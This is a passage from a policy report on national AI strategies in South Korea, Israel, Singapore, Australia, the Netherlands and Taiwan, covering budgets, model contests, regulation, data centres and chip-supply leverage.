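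The investors also have alternatives to Noetra. Evertiq's *Nvidia partners with Japan firms to advance physical AI* (2026) lists ten Japanese organisations that intend to join Nvidia's Cosmos Coalition, which is building open models for physical AI. Eight of them also take part in Noetra. Joining both is prudent for Fanuc or Sony, but if Nvidia's models prove good enough, these companies will have less reason to give Noetra their best data, especially as Noetra's own model for the physical world is not due until fiscal 2030.

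Nvidia also designs every processor in the cluster, so Noetra is most exposed before June 2028, while Washington could still block delivery, and again when the chips need replacing. Rapidus is unlikely to solve this soon, because it is a foundry and only makes chips that others design. Even if its AI chips arrive in fiscal 2028, another company would have to supply a design that can compete with Nvidia's. The chips for cars and robots are a more realistic link between the two projects, because running a finished model in a robot takes a far less powerful processor than training one.

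## What is South Korea building on its memory chips and conglomerates?

South Korea already has a chip industry that AI companies around the world depend on, while Japan is paying Rapidus to rebuild one. Samsung and SK Hynix, the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), have made enormous profits in 2026 because of a worldwide memory shortage. President Lee Jae Myung's government is spending part of the tax revenue from these profits on Korean AI models, data centres and robots. It wants South Korea to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China.

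### How memory profits reach the budget

*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.33 trillion won ($62.8 billion), or 80 per cent of its revenue, between July and September 2026. *Samsung отчиталась о рекордной операционной прибыли в III квартале* (ServerNews, 2026) puts Samsung's operating profit for the same quarter at 107.44 trillion won, a record for a technology company, though this also includes its phone business and loss-making foundry. The two companies' combined operating profit for the quarter was about 191 trillion won, equal to 23 per cent of the state's budget for 2027.

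HBM accounts for only part of this. It competes for factory capacity with ordinary DRAM, the working memory in servers, computers and phones. *삼성·SK하이닉스, 3분기 190조 육박...또 사상 최대* (권, 2026) cites a KB Securities estimate that HBM took 27 per cent of Samsung's DRAM capacity in 2025 and will take 40 per cent in 2027. Samsung can charge more for ordinary memory when it makes less of it. In September, buyers of high-capacity server memory were waiting up to 52 weeks for delivery instead of the usual six.

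The government expects tax revenue in 2027 to exceed its ten-year trend by 162.3 trillion won, mainly because of chips, and is putting the excess into a new Future Response Fund. It planned to spend 45.4 trillion won of this in 2027 on young people, growth industries, regions and education, and to draw on the fund when revenue falls (김, 2026, *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑*). The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. On 2 December the parties agreed on 39 trillion won of spending (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*).

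### What the state spends on AI

South Korea's total for AI spending depends on what officials count. President Lee promised 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) in 2027 for AI, chips, data centres and AI for machines, nearly twice the 2026 amount, as Stan (2026) reports in *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026) puts the science ministry's AI spending at 9.4 trillion won, or 57 per cent of the government's AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion. The 21.3 trillion won probably includes support for chipmaking that the 16.5 trillion leaves out. For 2026, Lee had asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won for AI, about three times the 2025 budget.

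The 2027 figures come from the government's proposal. Parliament then cut 6.2 trillion won from the whole budget and added 10.3 trillion. The final budget includes 4 trillion won for AI research and development, according to *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026).

The Public Growth Fund, a second source of money, plans to invest 150 trillion won of state and private finance over five years in AI, batteries, biotechnology and other industries. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports that AI companies had received over 8 trillion won by November 2026 and should get more than 10 trillion in 2027. The fund expects to get much of this money back, so its investments aren't comparable with research grants.

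### How the conglomerates divide the work

Large family-controlled groups dominate Korean industry, and the government relies on them for nearly every layer of the AI stack. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to four companies and the state. The table shows how they would share the chips.

| | Main role in AI | Nvidia GPUs planned |
|---|---|---|
| SK | HBM, data centres, SK Telecom's models | 50,000 |
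| Samsung | HBM and other memory, chip manufacturing, data centres | 50,000 |
| Hyundai | Self-driving cars, factory robots | 50,000 |
| Naver, an internet company | Cloud services, its own models | 60,000 |
| LG | Models, electronics and factory systems | No figure announced |
| Government | Shared computing for researchers and companies | 50,000 |

SK and Samsung have also agreed to supply memory for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Hyundai owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, so it can test AI models in its own machines and car plants, much as Noetra's investors hope to do in Japan.

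Nvidia was to deliver the chips to its customers in stages up to 2030. The government was to receive 13,000 first, a quarter of its allocation and 5 per cent of the total, and began allotting these to researchers and companies in early 2026. Further deliveries are hard to confirm because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have installed.

### Five teams and one rule

In June 2025 the science ministry launched a contest to develop a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies can adapt for many uses. The target was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. That August the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and promised them GPUs, data and help with hiring. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

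The main rule was that teams had to build their models "from scratch". They could borrow a published design, but they had to start with random weights and do all the training themselves. Within days of the first public presentation on 30 December 2025, the head of a rival start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

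The objection to Naver was stronger, because the part of its model that processes images used trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that it could replace this component. The ministry disagreed and eliminated Naver in January 2026, along with NC AI, which had the lowest score. The rule makes sense if the goal is to train Korean engineers. It matters less for security of supply, because Naver already had its own copy of the weights.

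The ministry then reopened a place. Naver declined to compete for it, and in February the start-up Motif Technologies joined the three remaining teams.

| Team | First model (parameters) | Model in August 2026 | Artificial Analysis score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE (236 billion) | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Still in |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 (519 billion) | A.X K2 | 35 | Still in |
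| Upstage | Solar Open (about 100 billion) | Solar Open2 | 37 | Still in |
| Motif | – | Motif 3 | 47 | Out, August 2026 |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED (32 billion) | – | – | Out, January 2026 |
| NC AI | VAETKI (about 100 billion) | – | – | Out, January 2026 |

### The best score loses

The scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Motif led by ten points but was eliminated from the national AI model project on 18 August. It filed an objection and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

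The marking scheme explains how this could happen. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' opinions for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The Artificial Analysis index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted it proportionally, Motif's lead over LG was worth

25 × (47 − 31) / 100 = 4 points

The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the experts' scores and 5 points apart in the users'. A team that came last with both groups could therefore lose 7.4 points, more than enough to cancel Motif's advantage. The ministry said Motif had done less well on usability. A contest to approach the world's best models should probably have given more weight to ability, though weaker usability is a fair reason to mark a product down.

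Some also suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. 유 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* that the government had already changed the contest's format and criteria more than once.

### How good are Korean models?

The science ministry counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea, which ranks third. This is good evidence that South Korea has several teams able to train large models, as few middle powers do. But the count weights all notable models equally, whether they lead the world or trail by a year. The contest may also have raised South Korea's figure, since the state was paying five teams to build large models at the same time.

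Direct comparisons are less favourable. In January LG reported that K-EXAONE averaged 72 points over 13 tests, slightly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which each scored just under 70. Those two rivals were open-weight models several months old, well below the closed models the two companies already sold. By October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was aiming only to bring the contest's models closer to the open-weight ones in use worldwide. The officials running the contest evidently no longer expected its models to reach 95 per cent of the frontier.

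The Korean models also have few users so far. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. The government's response is a public chatbot, AI for Everyone, that runs on Korean models. The government has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027 and chosen groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to operate the service. 서 reports that the money would rent about 2,000 Nvidia chips, which officials think can serve ten million people a day. At 5,000 people per chip, the service would have enough capacity for short questions but not for AI agents that work for hours.

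### A second, larger attempt

The preview of Anthropic's Mythos in April convinced officials that the contest was too small. In October the ministry announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government would buy shares, perhaps in a new company formed with the leading developers, and private investors would have to match its contribution. Most of the state's money would pay for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs. The budget is about 385 million won ($290,000) per GPU, which presumably covers servers, networking and operation as well as the chip.

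Each of the three remaining teams can use only about 1,000 GPUs, so the new project would have far more. It would still have little more than a third as many as Noetra's planned cluster in Japan, unless private partners bring their own. The ministry says the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

The sovereign model contest continues alongside the frontier project. The ministry expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027, a month before the frontier project starts, and they may join it or specialise in models for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, said that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model if it succeeded (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). But Bae argues that many factories and offices need something cheaper and more secure. He is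 right that a small model is often enough, but a business can already adapt a free one. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the claim that circumstances had changed, saying that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted a global AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and its parliament passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, that December. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 and, unlike Japan's, includes penalties. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label what it produces. The law adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which covers systems that could affect people's safety or rights in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending. Companies must manage the risks of these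 systems, explain their results where technically possible and keep a human in charge. Large foreign providers with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there.

The Act also has safety rules for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. SK Telecom's first contest model is well below this limit. If each of its 1,536 chips performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a generous assumption, the 73 days of training come to

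1,536 × 73 × 86,400 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>

or a tenth of the threshold. The frontier project could cross it. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 GPUs would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 116 days, and Rubin chips are faster. For now, the safety rules can apply only to foreign developers.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $23,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that small will not change how OpenAI or Google behaves, though a public order to correct a service might. Start-ups have more to fear from the paperwork. Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, surveyed 101 start-ups shortly before the law took effect and found that only 2 per cent had a formal plan for complying.

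### Profits, people and power

South Korea's conglomerates could finance a frontier model themselves from their memory profits if it were a good investment. Last summer, Samsung and SK Hynix together earned the equivalent of the state's 4.7 trillion won in less than two and a half days. SK Hynix alone plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026. The government can argue that it should still contribute because national security benefits people who own no shares, and its own stake would give the public part of any return. But if companies hesitate to match the state's money, that will strongly suggest they do not expect a profit.

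State support also tends to strengthen groups that are already powerful. Two of the three teams left in the contest belong to SK and LG, while the small company with the best benchmark result is out. Conglomerates have the data centres, factories and customers that a start-up lacks, so the state gets results sooner by working with them, but it may get fewer new companies.

Money cannot easily replace the researchers who leave. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry calculated that South Korea lost more AI specialists than it gained in 2024, ranking 35th of the 38 OECD countries for net gain or loss. The 2027 plan allocates 25 billion won to a programme for generative-AI talent and 3.85 trillion won to the Rubin chips. Other budgets also fund university courses, but new graduates need years to gain the experience of a researcher who has moved to California.

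Electricity is scarce where the companies most want it. At the same power per GPU as Noetra's cluster, 260,000 GPUs would need about 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, though older chips need less. The new chip factories at Yongin, near Seoul, will eventually need more than ten times as much. Many of the country's power stations are on the southern and eastern coasts, and local opposition has delayed the transmission lines to the capital. The government is therefore steering data centres towards the south-west, where solar and wind power are plentiful but engineers are harder to recruit.

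### If memory prices fall

The memory chip business has always had booms and slumps. In 2023 SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion, and national tax revenue fell 56 trillion won short of the government's forecast. Samsung paid no corporate tax the following year.

*SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business* (Hsiao, 2026) reports signs that this pattern is weakening. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the shortage to last through 2030. The company has an interest in predicting a long shortage. Customers may press for new terms if market prices collapse, but the contracts should at least slow a fall.

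The 2027 budget is fairly safe because companies will pay much of that year's tax on 2026 profits, but the risk begins in 2028. If the government leaves most of the Future Response Fund unspent, the fund would cover a shortfall the size of 2023's. The larger problem is that if memory prices fell, the cause would probably be American companies cutting their spending on AI. South Korea would then lose tax revenue while its stakes in AI companies lost value, and the conglomerates would have less money to match the state's investment.

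## What have Israel, Singapore, Australia and the Netherlands chosen?

South Korea is trying to supply nearly every layer of the AI stack itself. Israel, Singapore, Australia and the Netherlands have smaller populations and have had to be more selective. Israel builds on its military and its cyber-security companies, Singapore concentrates on adopting AI, Australia offers land and power for data centres, and the Netherlands works largely through the EU.

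### Israel: military demand and a small supercomputer

Israel's main advantage in AI is having its armed forces and intelligence services as demanding customers. They need software for drones, surveillance and cyber defence, and they train many of the engineers who later found companies. Chatham House calls Israel's approach to sovereign AI "highly securitized". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, the national AI directorate thinks the country is strongest at combining AI with cyber security and at inventing practical tools for the front line, such as defences against drones.

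Israel's civilian plan is much weaker. On 16 June 2026 the government approved a national programme that includes a quantum computer, an AI institute and a goal of 100,000 AI processors (Israel National News, *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2026). Two months later Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* called it the fourth such plan since 2019 and found no itemised budget in it. The directorate has NIS 3 billion (roughly $1 billion) for 2026, while 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would cost about $13.5 billion. Officials would reportedly settle for 3,000 to 6,000 and encourage private companies to buy the rest.

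Israel's existing flagship is a national supercomputer, part of an earlier programme for which the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) had NIS 500 million to spend by 2027. The authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026) offers 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors at below-market prices, 70 per cent of them for companies training models and the rest for basic research. A company must take at least 16, so at most 43 companies can use the industrial share at once. Globes estimates the machine's full capacity at 4,000 processors and considers the project inadequate for either industry or universities.

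The authority says the machine frees Israeli companies from "reliance on foreign infrastructure", which is only partly true. Nebius, which runs it, is headquartered in Amsterdam, and the processors are American. Google and Amazon took part in a preliminary tender but withdrew, CTech reports. As of August, the government planned to put its next supercomputer abroad because it could build faster there. In Israel, the electricity regulator had stopped approving grid connections for data centres during a four-month review, and the American cloud company CoreWeave had dropped its plans to enter the market.

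Israel also depends on American capital and goodwill. Foreign investors, most of them American, finance much of its start-up sector. Decart, one of its most promising AI developers, was heading for a sale to Anthropic in August. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Israel's good relations with the White House did not prevent this, because the decision was Microsoft's.

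The directorate has since invited proposals for an Israeli language model that would keep working if foreign companies withdrew theirs. In August the directorate still did not know who would build the model. The directorate's head, Erez Askal, warned in November that states without a plan would lose much of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years. The national institute launched that month is to work on nine challenges, including health care and education, and aims to carry out five missions within a year (i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026)).

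### Singapore: adoption, languages and ties to both powers

Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its energy, so it cannot compete on the size of its data centres. Its December 2023 strategy is mainly about using AI well. The digital ministry's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (MDDI, 2026) sets ten priorities and launches national "missions" in advanced manufacturing, finance, connectivity and health care. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs the council that oversees them.

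Singapore's government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030, more than six times the budget of its 2017 programme. Businesses get separate tax incentives, grants and courses under the Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026). The government particularly wants "bilingual" workers, meaning nurses, engineers or bankers who know their own field and can apply AI to it. This suits Singapore, which will buy most of its AI models, because these workers will remain useful whichever model is best.

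The best-known Singaporean project is SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open-weight models from the state-funded programme AI Singapore. The team trained the first versions, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, from scratch in 2023. From 2024 it instead trained existing foreign models further on South-East Asian text, which needs far less compute. It started with Meta's Llama, then used Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 added a version based on Alibaba's Qwen.

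The Qwen version of SEA-LION came first among open models of its size in AI Singapore's own tests of the region's languages. Better evidence of SEA-LION's value is that Indonesian companies built some of their Sahabat-AI models on it. A project that Chatham House quotes as "built by Indonesians for Indonesians" is therefore partly based on a Singaporean adaptation of American models. SEA-LION has given Singapore some regional standing at modest cost, though Google, Meta and Alibaba did most of the expensive training.

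Singapore also publishes free testing tools. AI Verify, from 2022, checks systems against principles such as fairness and robustness, and Project Moonshot, from 2024, runs benchmarks and simulated attacks on language models. Tran argues that such tools can bring influence because nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so trust depends on the institutions that certify and audit it. On this view, a state with good ties to both Washington and Beijing is well placed to provide those institutions. The argument is plausible for a bank that wants one test for several Asian markets, but less convincing for the United States and China, which have shown no sign of accepting a Singaporean certificate in place of their own checks.

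The chip trade puts those good ties at risk. Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its sales in the 2025 financial year to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Much of the difference is innocent, because multinational companies often pay through a Singapore office, but the same arrangement can hide a buyer in China. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving suppliers about who would use AI servers that went on to Malaysia. The cases involved about US$390 million. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but using its own fraud law let it act against a trade that worried Washington without formally joining American sanctions on China.

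### Australia: land, power and a reversal on regulation

Australia has the space and energy that Singapore lacks. When Tim Ayres, the industry minister, launched the National AI Plan in December 2025, the *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute* listed Australia's advantages as plentiful land, renewable energy, closeness to Asian markets, stable government and membership of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

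The plan itself brought little new money. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) counts more than A$460 million of existing funding, of which A$362 million is research grants. Ayres added A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. The government is also setting up GovAI, a secure hosting service where public agencies can develop their own AI tools, but was still only "considering" what role Australian-made models should play.

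Private companies were to supply the infrastructure, and the government said that the data centres they had announced could be worth over A$100 billion. It gave three examples:

| | First stage or announced sum | At full size |
|---|---|---|
| Firmus, Project Southgate | A$4.5 billion | A$73.3 billion |
| Amazon | A$20 billion | A$20 billion |
| Microsoft | A$5 billion | A$5 billion |
| Total | A$29.5 billion | A$98.3 billion |

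Southgate is the flagship project, and most of the larger total depends on it growing to 16 times its initial size. The result at the plan's launch was a long list of promised investments, of which about A$30 billion was firmer.

The plan also dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. Ayres argued that privacy, consumer and workplace laws already covered AI, and that a single catch-all act would duplicate them and soon go out of date. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a major reversal and linked it to the aim of attracting data centres.

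Australia's purely voluntary approach to AI lasted seven months. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards, which a new unit will draft, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concludes that the government now thinks AI needs rules of its own. One concern was the electricity used by data centres. They consumed about 4 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 2 per cent of the power on the main eastern grid, and forecasters expect their consumption to triple by 2030. *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Albanese wants large sites to supply more power to the grid than they take from it.

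Australia still does not plan a single AI act. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes separate duties, each with its own date. The government's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), proposes rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and safety conditions, including incident reporting, for anyone training frontier models in Australia. Legislation is due in early 2027. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will also have to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people.

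Australia's rules on frontier training would apply to work that no company yet does there. The Office of AI is supposed to "unlock" such training, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* confirms that the government has ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. Singapore has had a similar exception since 2021. Australia would offer developers more electricity, but Singapore's copyright law would be easier for them.

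Australia's minerals give it another way to be useful to the United States. In October 2025 Albanese and President Trump signed an agreement to support US$8.5 billion of critical-minerals projects. But mines take years to open, and Australia still imports its AI processors and the leading models. The government lists access to advanced chips among the country's attractions, though that access depends on American export policy. The June 2026 directive applied to Australian users even though Australia is a member of Five Eyes.

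### The Netherlands: European rules and a lawful language model

The Netherlands has less freedom than the other three countries to write its own AI rules, because the EU's AI Act applies there directly. But the Act has more force than anything in those countries. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the jurisdictions they mapped, only the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models. The European Commission enforces that requirement, so the Dutch government can influence it only as one of 27 members.

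The Dutch government funds AI through several programmes. One of them, AiNed, supports research and adoption and received about €200 million from a national growth fund, but a new coalition cancelled the fund's remaining rounds in 2024. A July 2025 digital strategy made AI one of six priorities for public bodies, along with cloud services and digital resilience.

The Dutch flagship project is an AI facility in the northern city of Groningen, with a supercomputer and a centre to help companies and researchers use it. Its budget is about €200 million, less than a quarter of what Britain has promised for its next national machine. The national government is paying €70 million, and the region is paying €60 million from development money provided after decades of earthquakes caused by gas extraction. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, selected the project in October 2025 and is to contribute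 the rest. The expertise centre was scheduled to open in 2026 and the supercomputer, which is not yet running, in 2027.

GPT-NL, the Dutch language model, is a much smaller project. Three public or non-profit bodies started it in 2023 with €13.5 million: the research organisation TNO, the universities' computing provider SURF, and the national forensic institute. They are training it from scratch on text they have permission to use. Dutch news publishers agreed to supply their archives in return for a share of the licence income. Getting permission goes further than EU law requires, since the team could have mined much public text unless its owners had objected. It has meant less training data and a slower start, with training beginning only in 2025, but a court or police force can find out what went into the model. GPT-NL is unlikely to match a good foreign open-weight model in general ability,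 and it will be worth having only if public bodies value knowing what it was trained on enough to use it.

These sums are tiny compared with the revenue of the Dutch chip-equipment industry. ASML had sales of €28.3 billion in 2024, equal to the whole GPT-NL budget about every four hours. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French model developer Mistral, almost a hundred times what the Dutch state gave GPT-NL. The Netherlands is not trying to become a large host of data centres either. Since 2024 its planning rules have limited new hyperscale data centres to two areas in the north, and much of its electricity grid is full.

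### What each country offers, and who could stop it

| | What larger states need from it | What it has given up building, at least for now | Outside decision that could undo its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Military and cyber tools, skilled engineers | A public supercomputer with tens of thousands of chips | American companies or officials withdraw cloud services, models or chips |
| Singapore | A trusted base for business across South-East Asia | Base models and very large data centres | Washington limits chip sales because of diversion to China |
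| Australia | Sites and power for data centres, critical minerals | Chips and frontier models | American companies take their data centres elsewhere |
| Netherlands | Chipmaking machines | Large general-purpose models, hyperscale hosting | The EU cuts its funding, or the US blocks the processors for Groningen |

Only the Dutch machines are hard to replace. Data centres can go to Canada or the Gulf instead of Australia, and several countries have good military engineers. But the machines come from a private company that grew up long before the Dutch state had an AI policy, and the Groningen facility and GPT-NL do nothing to make them harder to replace.

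The four countries would also have very different amounts of warning. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit within about seven weeks of the newspaper report. American limits on chips would hold back Singapore's next computers but leave its present ones running. Australia's plan could fail without anyone announcing a decision, if Southgate stopped after its first stage.

Singapore has prepared best for losing a supplier of models. AI Singapore keeps its own regional text and tests, and it worked with base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba in less than two years. If one of these companies stops publishing models, the team can train another company's model on the same data. This approach will not help a Singaporean bank that relies on a closed American model, but it costs far less than Israel's goal of 100,000 processors.

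## How much leverage do Taiwan and other chip producers have?

Four middle powers have companies that make something AI developers can hardly buy anywhere else: the Netherlands with ASML, Taiwan with TSMC, South Korea with its memory makers, and Japan with its suppliers of chemicals and tools used alongside ASML's machines. In principle, any of the four governments could have answered the June 2026 directive by holding back exports, but there is no sign that any of them threatened to.

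### How long would each supplier take to replace?

| Chokepoint | Main suppliers | Alternatives | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, 72.5% of all revenue and about 90% of the most advanced chips | Samsung, Intel | Five years or more |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most AI processors | ASE, Amkor, Intel | Two to three years |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% | Micron 18% | Two years or more |
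| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | None on sale | Around ten years |
| Photoresists | Japanese companies, about 90% | American and Korean companies | One to three years |
| Coating machines | Tokyo Electron, about 90% | Smaller Asian makers | Several years |

The Dutch and Japanese shares, and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, are long-standing industry estimates. The replacement times are rough judgements based on how long companies take to build factories and test new suppliers.

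TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes cheap chips for televisions, so the figure understates TSMC's hold on AI chips. Samsung is second with 5.9 per cent, and TSMC's production lines for AI processors are full, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). A customer that wanted to leave would have to find spare capacity elsewhere and redesign its chip for another company's process, which takes a year or more. New factories take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024.

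TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Its CoWoS process joins a processor to its HBM through very fine wiring in a piece of silicon. In 2025 TSMC still had to send wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for this step.

Market shares in HBM change faster. SK Hynix's share fell from 58 to 50 per cent in one quarter, as EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports. But Samsung, which is also Korean, gained the most, and Micron could not quickly replace both companies. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), expects the main new memory factories to start production only in 2028.

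ASML has the strongest position. The industry needed about two decades to make extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light usable for printing chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for the first working chip.

These machines print circuits on photoresist, a light-sensitive film that Tokyo Electron's equipment spreads and develops. Chemists in other countries can make photoresists, but a chipmaker tests a new one for months because a slight impurity can ruin a whole batch.

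### When does a chokepoint give bargaining power?

A government can use a chokepoint as leverage if customers cannot find a substitute in time, the company has to obey the government, the country can bear its own losses, and the other side cannot respond with a stronger threat.

The four producers' products are fairly hard to replace, but an embargo would take effect slowly. A wafer spends about three months in the factory and customers hold some stock, so AI companies would hardly notice one for the first few months. The processors already in their data centres would keep running. Washington, by contrast, made Mythos and Fable unavailable within hours.

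All four governments have adequate legal control, since they license exports of advanced technology. Taiwan's National Development Fund also owns about 6 per cent of TSMC, and a Japanese state-backed fund bought JSR, a leading photoresist maker, in 2024. But foreigners own most of TSMC's shares, and its largest customers are American. If TSMC's managers thought the government might order an embargo, they would have good reason to move more work abroad.

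Suppose Taiwan stopped all of TSMC's shipments for six months to pressure the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion and an operating margin of 58.7 per cent (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Two such quarters bring in about $93 billion, of which about $55 billion is operating profit. Idle factories cost almost as much as busy ones, so the loss would be close to the full $93 billion.

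For the American side, Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, or $350 billion in six months. Assume that 60 per cent of this pays for hardware that needs TSMC's chips, that half of the price is margin for American chip designers and server makers, and that the hardware would earn 30 per cent a year:

- purchases stopped: 0.6 × $350 billion = $210 billion
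- margin lost: 0.5 × $210 billion = $105 billion
- earnings lost because the hardware arrives six months late: $210 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ $32 billion

The United States would lose about $137 billion, one and a half times Taiwan's loss. But that is only about 0.4 per cent of America's annual output of more than $31 trillion, while Taiwan would lose about 9 per cent of its roughly $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out phones, cars and a probable stock-market crash, all of which would raise the American figure considerably. The American loss would have to be about twenty times higher to match Taiwan's as a share of output.

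South Korea would lose much less money by stopping its HBM exports. Bernstein, an American investment firm, estimates third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The SK Hynix figure is only about a tenth of the company's revenue. When technical problems delayed its newest HBM in 2026, SK Hynix switched some capacity to ordinary memory, which is also scarce and very profitable. The main risk for South Korea would be American retaliation, since it relies on US troops for its defence.

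### Taiwan's own AI programme

Taiwan has done less with AI than one might expect from its chip industry. In 2025 the government launched ten AI infrastructure projects, emphasizing silicon photonics, quantum computing and robotics, and set a goal of NT$15 trillion (roughly $500 billion) in economic output by 2040. That December, parliament passed an AI Basic Act, which sets out principles and directs ministries to develop rules but contains no penalties for companies.

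Taiwan's public computing capacity is also modest. The newest machine at the national supercomputing centre has about 1,700 Nvidia H200 processors. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that it would work with the government and Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to build a system with 10,000 Blackwell processors. Taiwan has to buy these processors from Nvidia like any other customer, even though TSMC makes them.

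Electricity supply limits how much capacity Taiwan can add. Taiwan imports over 95 per cent of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. The state power company stopped approving large data centres in the north of the island in 2024. Because Taiwan depends on imported fuel, a Chinese blockade could also stop the chip factories without attacking them.

### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese see TSMC above all as protection against China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. According to the "silicon shield" argument, Beijing will hesitate to start a war that would destroy factories it needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of global output.

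Taiwan's chip industry gives it less leverage over China than it once did. American controls already prevent TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Chinese customers, so China would lose less if TSMC's factories stopped. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has 5.4 per cent of the world market and is growing quickly. China's leaders also treat Taiwan as a matter of national unity, and might accept enormous economic losses over it.

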